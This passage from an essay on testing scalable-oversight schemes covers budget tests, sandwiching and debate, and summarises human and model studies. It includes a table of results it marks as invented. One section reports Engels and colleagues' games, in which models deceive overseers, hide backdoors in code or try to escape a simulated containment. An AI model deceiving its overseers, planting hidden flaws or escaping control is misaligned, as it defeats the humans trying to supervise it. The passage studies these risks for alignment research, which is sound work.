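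The replacements can also spoil the test. An expert who knows the answer may reveal it through the choice of subquestions, so the expert should not see the answer either. A perfect checker makes a multiple-choice test worthless, because the overseer can try every option until one passes. Without distillation, there are soon too many subquestions to answer if every repetition asks its own, so this comparison has to use a shallow tree.

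### An invented example

Suppose that researchers collect the plans of 400 old transit networks, each with 200 stations. For each network, the scheme has to say which pair of stations carried the most journeys in the tenth year. There are 19,900 possible pairs, so even 64 blind guesses with a perfect checker would succeed only 0.3 per cent of the time. At the smallest budget, ten people work on each network for an hour each. The authority requires 90 per cent. All the results are invented:

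| Condition | Budget 1 | Budget 4 | Budget 16 | Budget 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme as designed | 40% | 52% | 58% | 61% |
| An expert divides the questions | 46% | 60% | 67% | 70% |
| A perfect checker judges the answers | 48% | 66% | 80% | 91% |
| No distillation | 42% | 54% | 60% | 63% |

In the scheme as designed, each fourfold increase in budget adds half as many points as the one before (12, then 6, then 3). If each gain is a fraction *g* of the previous one, all later gains add up to the most recent gain times *g*/(1 − *g*). Here *g* is one half, so further increases would add only 3 more points in total, which puts the ceiling at about 64 per cent.

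Removing distillation adds 2 points at every budget, so distillation loses little. Expert division helps more, but the gains still shrink by about half with each budget increase, and the score is approaching about 73 per cent. With a perfect checker, the scheme scores above 90 per cent, so it must be producing many right answers that the overseer fails to recognise. The authority should look for better ways to judge answers, since it would waste most of any money it spent on more copies.

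If people both divide the questions badly and choose badly among the answers, replacing either ingredient alone may do little, so the researchers would have to try combinations. Replacing or keeping each of the three ingredients gives eight combinations, or 32 runs at four budgets. If the plateau remains when all three are replaced, the cause may be something else, such as an hour being too short.

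If the researchers use a different set of 400 networks at each budget, the last gain of 3 points could also be due to chance, because the difference between two scores would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 4,800 networks per budget. The researchers would need fewer if they used the same networks at every budget with new workers, because a hard network would then lower every score.

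Testing a series of budgets can't show what happens beyond the largest one. This doesn't matter to a developer who could never exceed 64 times the present budget, but someone who hopes, as Shah does, that enormous organisations work differently will not accept a plateau at 64 times as final.

Running all four conditions with people would take 1.36 million hours, or about 680 years of full-time work for one person. Researchers would have to use far fewer tasks or let models do most of the work. Using models is reasonable in a test of IDA, where the helpers are models, but it gives weaker evidence about what a tree of people could do.

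### Results that mislead

Inexperienced workers can produce a plateau unrelated to the scheme. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked whether sentences written by an AI model were accurate. Without help, their ratings were right 75.1 per cent of the time at first and 82.7 per cent in a later round, when the same pool of people had more practice. Researchers can let workers practise on separate tasks until their scores stop rising, then repeat the test at the smallest budget after all the others to see whether the workers improved along the way.

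A rising curve can be just as misleading if one worker solves the whole task. Suppose that 2 per cent of workers could solve it alone within the hour and that everyone recognises a correct solution. A group of ten includes such a worker 18 per cent of the time, a group of forty 55 per cent, and a group of 160 96 per cent. The curve therefore climbs steeply even if nobody divides the task, which may be how some of Ought's relays succeeded. The test needs a control group in which the same number of people each attempt the whole task alone. Only the scheme's advantage over that group is evidence that factoring helps.

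People differ enough for this to matter. In one of two trials that Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe in *Confirmation bias*, ten people answered hard questions using only web searches. Two of them scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 people who also saw an AI model's answers.

The answers may also be available outside the test. A model's training data may include information about the old transit networks, and a worker may find the results online. Recchia and colleagues used new questions or rewrote published ones so that nobody could find the answer by searching for the exact wording. Researchers can also change some details of a task so that the right answer changes. If the model still gives the original answer, it has probably memorized it.

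The hardest problem to avoid is that the test tasks may be too easy. Their answers are known only because somebody has solved them or time has settled them, and neither is true of the tasks that matter most to a developer. The best researchers can do is sort the tasks by difficulty, perhaps by how long an expert needs, and find the plateau for each group. If the plateau falls from 95 per cent on one-hour tasks to 80 per cent on one-day tasks and 60 per cent on one-week tasks, a developer with a one-year task should expect a low plateau.

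### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, proposed a test of this kind in 2021 and called it sandwiching. The model is better at a task than its users but worse than experts, hence the name. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts or anything experts have written. Experts then score the result. For example, people with no medical training might try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, and doctors would judge the advice at the end. If the non-experts fail, the researchers change the method and try again. They hope to find a method that non-experts can use correctly on the first attempt, since no experts will be able to correct them when models know more than anyone.

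Wentworth thought the results were easy to predict. He compared the non-experts and the model to a business owner who knows no law and a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. He expected that pair to write a worse contract than an owner who was also an expert in law, even though people have had centuries and plenty of money to solve this problem. Another commenter replied that sandwiching need not involve factoring. The researchers withhold the correct answers, and the participants may try anything that works. Sandwiching therefore supplies the hidden answers that a budget test needs, but the test also requires someone to vary the budget.

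The first study was Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. It used an early Anthropic chat model and replaced the experts with existing answer keys. One group of people answered 100 exam questions from the benchmark MMLU with the model's help and another 100 without it. A second group did the same with questions about stories of some 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question, which was too short to read the story. The percentages of right answers were:

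| | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57 | 49 |
| Four people voting, without the model | 66 | 50 |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66 | 67 |
| One person with the model | 75 | 77 |
| Four people voting, each with the model | 78 | 86 |
| Experts, from earlier estimates | 90 | 94 |

People with the model beat both the model and people alone, which seems to contradict Wentworth, though they still fell short of experts. But a very simple strategy could explain the gain on the exam questions. Each question had four options, so an unaided score of 57.2 per cent is what a person would get by knowing 43 per cent of the answers and guessing the rest. If that person copied the model whenever they didn't know, and the model was right on 57.2 per cent of those questions, as it was overall with simple prompting, the pair would score

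0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76.

The pairs scored 75.4 per cent. The calculation is generous, since the model probably does worse on questions that people find hard, but the pairs could have got this score without judging the model's reasoning well. Recchia and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they reanalysed the data. On exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right, though this may be because they talked longer about harder questions. The same calculation gives 72 per cent for the stories, about five points below the real score, so the participants probably did add something there, for instance by asking the model for quotations and looking them up in the text.

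The study also illustrates two of the false readings. Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each group of five because those two scored 84 and 89 per cent alone, far better than the others and better than the model. They also told participants the right answer after each question. Participants seem to have learned little from this, since their average score with the model's help rose by only 0.7 points from the first half to the second.

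The study tested only two budgets, one person and a vote of four. With the model's help, going from one to four added 9 points on the stories and 3 on the exam questions, but with 100 questions a gain of 3 points could easily be chance. Two budgets are too few to show whether the gains shrink as the budget grows, so the study gives almost no evidence about which limit applies.

### How oversight scales with ability

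A later study measured how well a weaker model can oversee a stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had many language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping. They rated skill with Elo scores, the system that chess players use. If the opponent's score is *E*_H and the overseer's is *E*_G, the overseer wins with probability

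1/(1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)).

An overseer 400 points behind its opponent wins one game in eleven. Each model had a general score, taken from a public ranking of chat models, and separate scores as overseer and opponent in each game. The researchers fitted lines to show how skill in a game rises with general ability. In the debate game, better models made better judges but were no harder to judge as debaters. In a game about hiding flaws in computer programs, general ability helped the opponent more than the overseer.

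They then used these lines to calculate what would happen in a chain, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the overseer of the next. The chain resembles the rounds of IDA, and it succeeds only if every step does. Suppose that the final system is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, that skill rises point for point with general ability on both sides, and that the game favours the overseer just enough to make a direct contest even. With *n* steps, the overseer leads by 800(1 − 1/*n*) points at each step, and the whole chain succeeds with probability

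[1/(1 + 10^(−2(1 − 1/*n*)))]^*n*.

One step succeeds 50 per cent of the time, two steps 83 per cent and five steps 88 per cent. After that, the extra chances to fail outweigh the larger lead, and the success rate falls to 78 per cent with twenty steps. If the task required a 95 per cent success rate, no number of steps would be enough. More checks within each step might still help, but the calculation doesn't include them.

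For their own games, Engels and colleagues chose the best number of steps and estimated success against a system 400 points stronger than the first overseer:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one liar in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
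| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

The debate figure looks best, but a judge would be right half the time just by guessing. All four figures would be worrying if they carried over to real systems, but the games are much simpler than real oversight, and the models deceived only because the researchers told them to.

The study bears only indirectly on the dispute over cost and capability. It varied the overseer's ability, which the definitions of the two limits hold fixed. It varied the number of steps only in a calculation that treats each step as independent. It didn't vary the number of copies, checks or hours of human work, so its results don't show whether an overseer who keeps losing would start winning with a larger budget.

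### Trials of people who judge AI work

Recchia and colleagues tested whether people do better than a model they know is right "most of the time, but not all of the time". The questions covered law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, so most participants knew little about them. In the first trial, 192 people each questioned a chat model on four problems. The model's own answers were right 75 per cent of the time, but people's answers after talking to it were right only 71 per cent of the time. One commenter on Wentworth's 2022 argument had predicted a stage like this, saying that people would at first beat models, then a person with a model would beat either alone, and eventually people would only make the model's answers worse.

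In the second trial, 106 freelancers saw the model's answers and spent about twenty minutes researching each of 48 questions. They scored 74 per cent, or 73 per cent if the model also suggested what to look up. The ten people who worked without AI scored 73 per cent on average. After their research, people were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, so more time may make people surer of a mistake instead of helping them correct it. The trial came close to testing this. People in its second wave could take longer than twenty minutes and earned $15 for each right answer, but few took the extra time. Neither trial varied the budget in steps, so neither can separate the two limits.

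Debate seems to help people more than advice from a single model. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, with 448 sessions for each kind of help. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after two models argued opposite sides, and went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after one model argued for a side chosen at random. Every session had three rounds, so the trial varied how people checked the claims while holding the budget fixed. It is evidence that a different way of checking can raise accuracy on the same budget, but it doesn't show whether ten rounds would do better than three.

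The trial closest to a budget test is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), which collected 507 judgments from people on little-known scientific and technical subjects. About half the participants started with a false belief about the subject. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the accuracy of single judges from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, on questions where guessing would give 50. The accuracy of panels using weighted voting rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Panels gained about 20 points from the debate and single judges about 16, so most of the improvement came from the debate, and voting may have added only a little.

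Carro and colleagues also varied panel size, from three to seven judges. When the judges were language models, no way of combining them made a group significantly more accurate, even as the number of judges grew. This is some evidence of a plateau for model judges, but the range is narrow, and some of the models already scored about 85 per cent before the debate. When similar judges discussed a case, outnumbered judges were more likely to abandon a correct answer than to correct a wrong one. Extra discussion can therefore spread a mistake, although this pattern reversed in panels of dissimilar judges.

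Jain and colleagues used more tasks, asking people to check 1,918 sentences. An AI system that searched the web was right about 87.7 per cent of them, compared with 75.1 per cent for one person and 80.6 per cent for a vote of five or six people. Five people with independent errors would have reached about 90 per cent, so the voters must have found many of the same sentences hard. Accuracy was highest when the AI system judged the sentences it was confident about and people voted on the other 280. When the voters could see the evidence the system had found, but not its reasoning or verdict, overall accuracy reached 91.3 per cent. In the later round with more experienced people, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the system's reasoning, verdict and confidence made their ratings worse.

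This trial varied the kind of help people received, but it changed the budget only by replacing single ratings with a vote. On the 280 difficult sentences, voting raised the accuracy of people who saw the evidence from 75.1 to 84.5 per cent. Nobody knows whether a larger vote would raise it further, but finding out would take fairly little work. Sixteen times as many voters would mean about 88 ratings per sentence, or some 1,700 hours at the original trial's pace. If accuracy stayed near 85 per cent, the researchers could then give the voters a perfect source of evidence and see whether accuracy rose.
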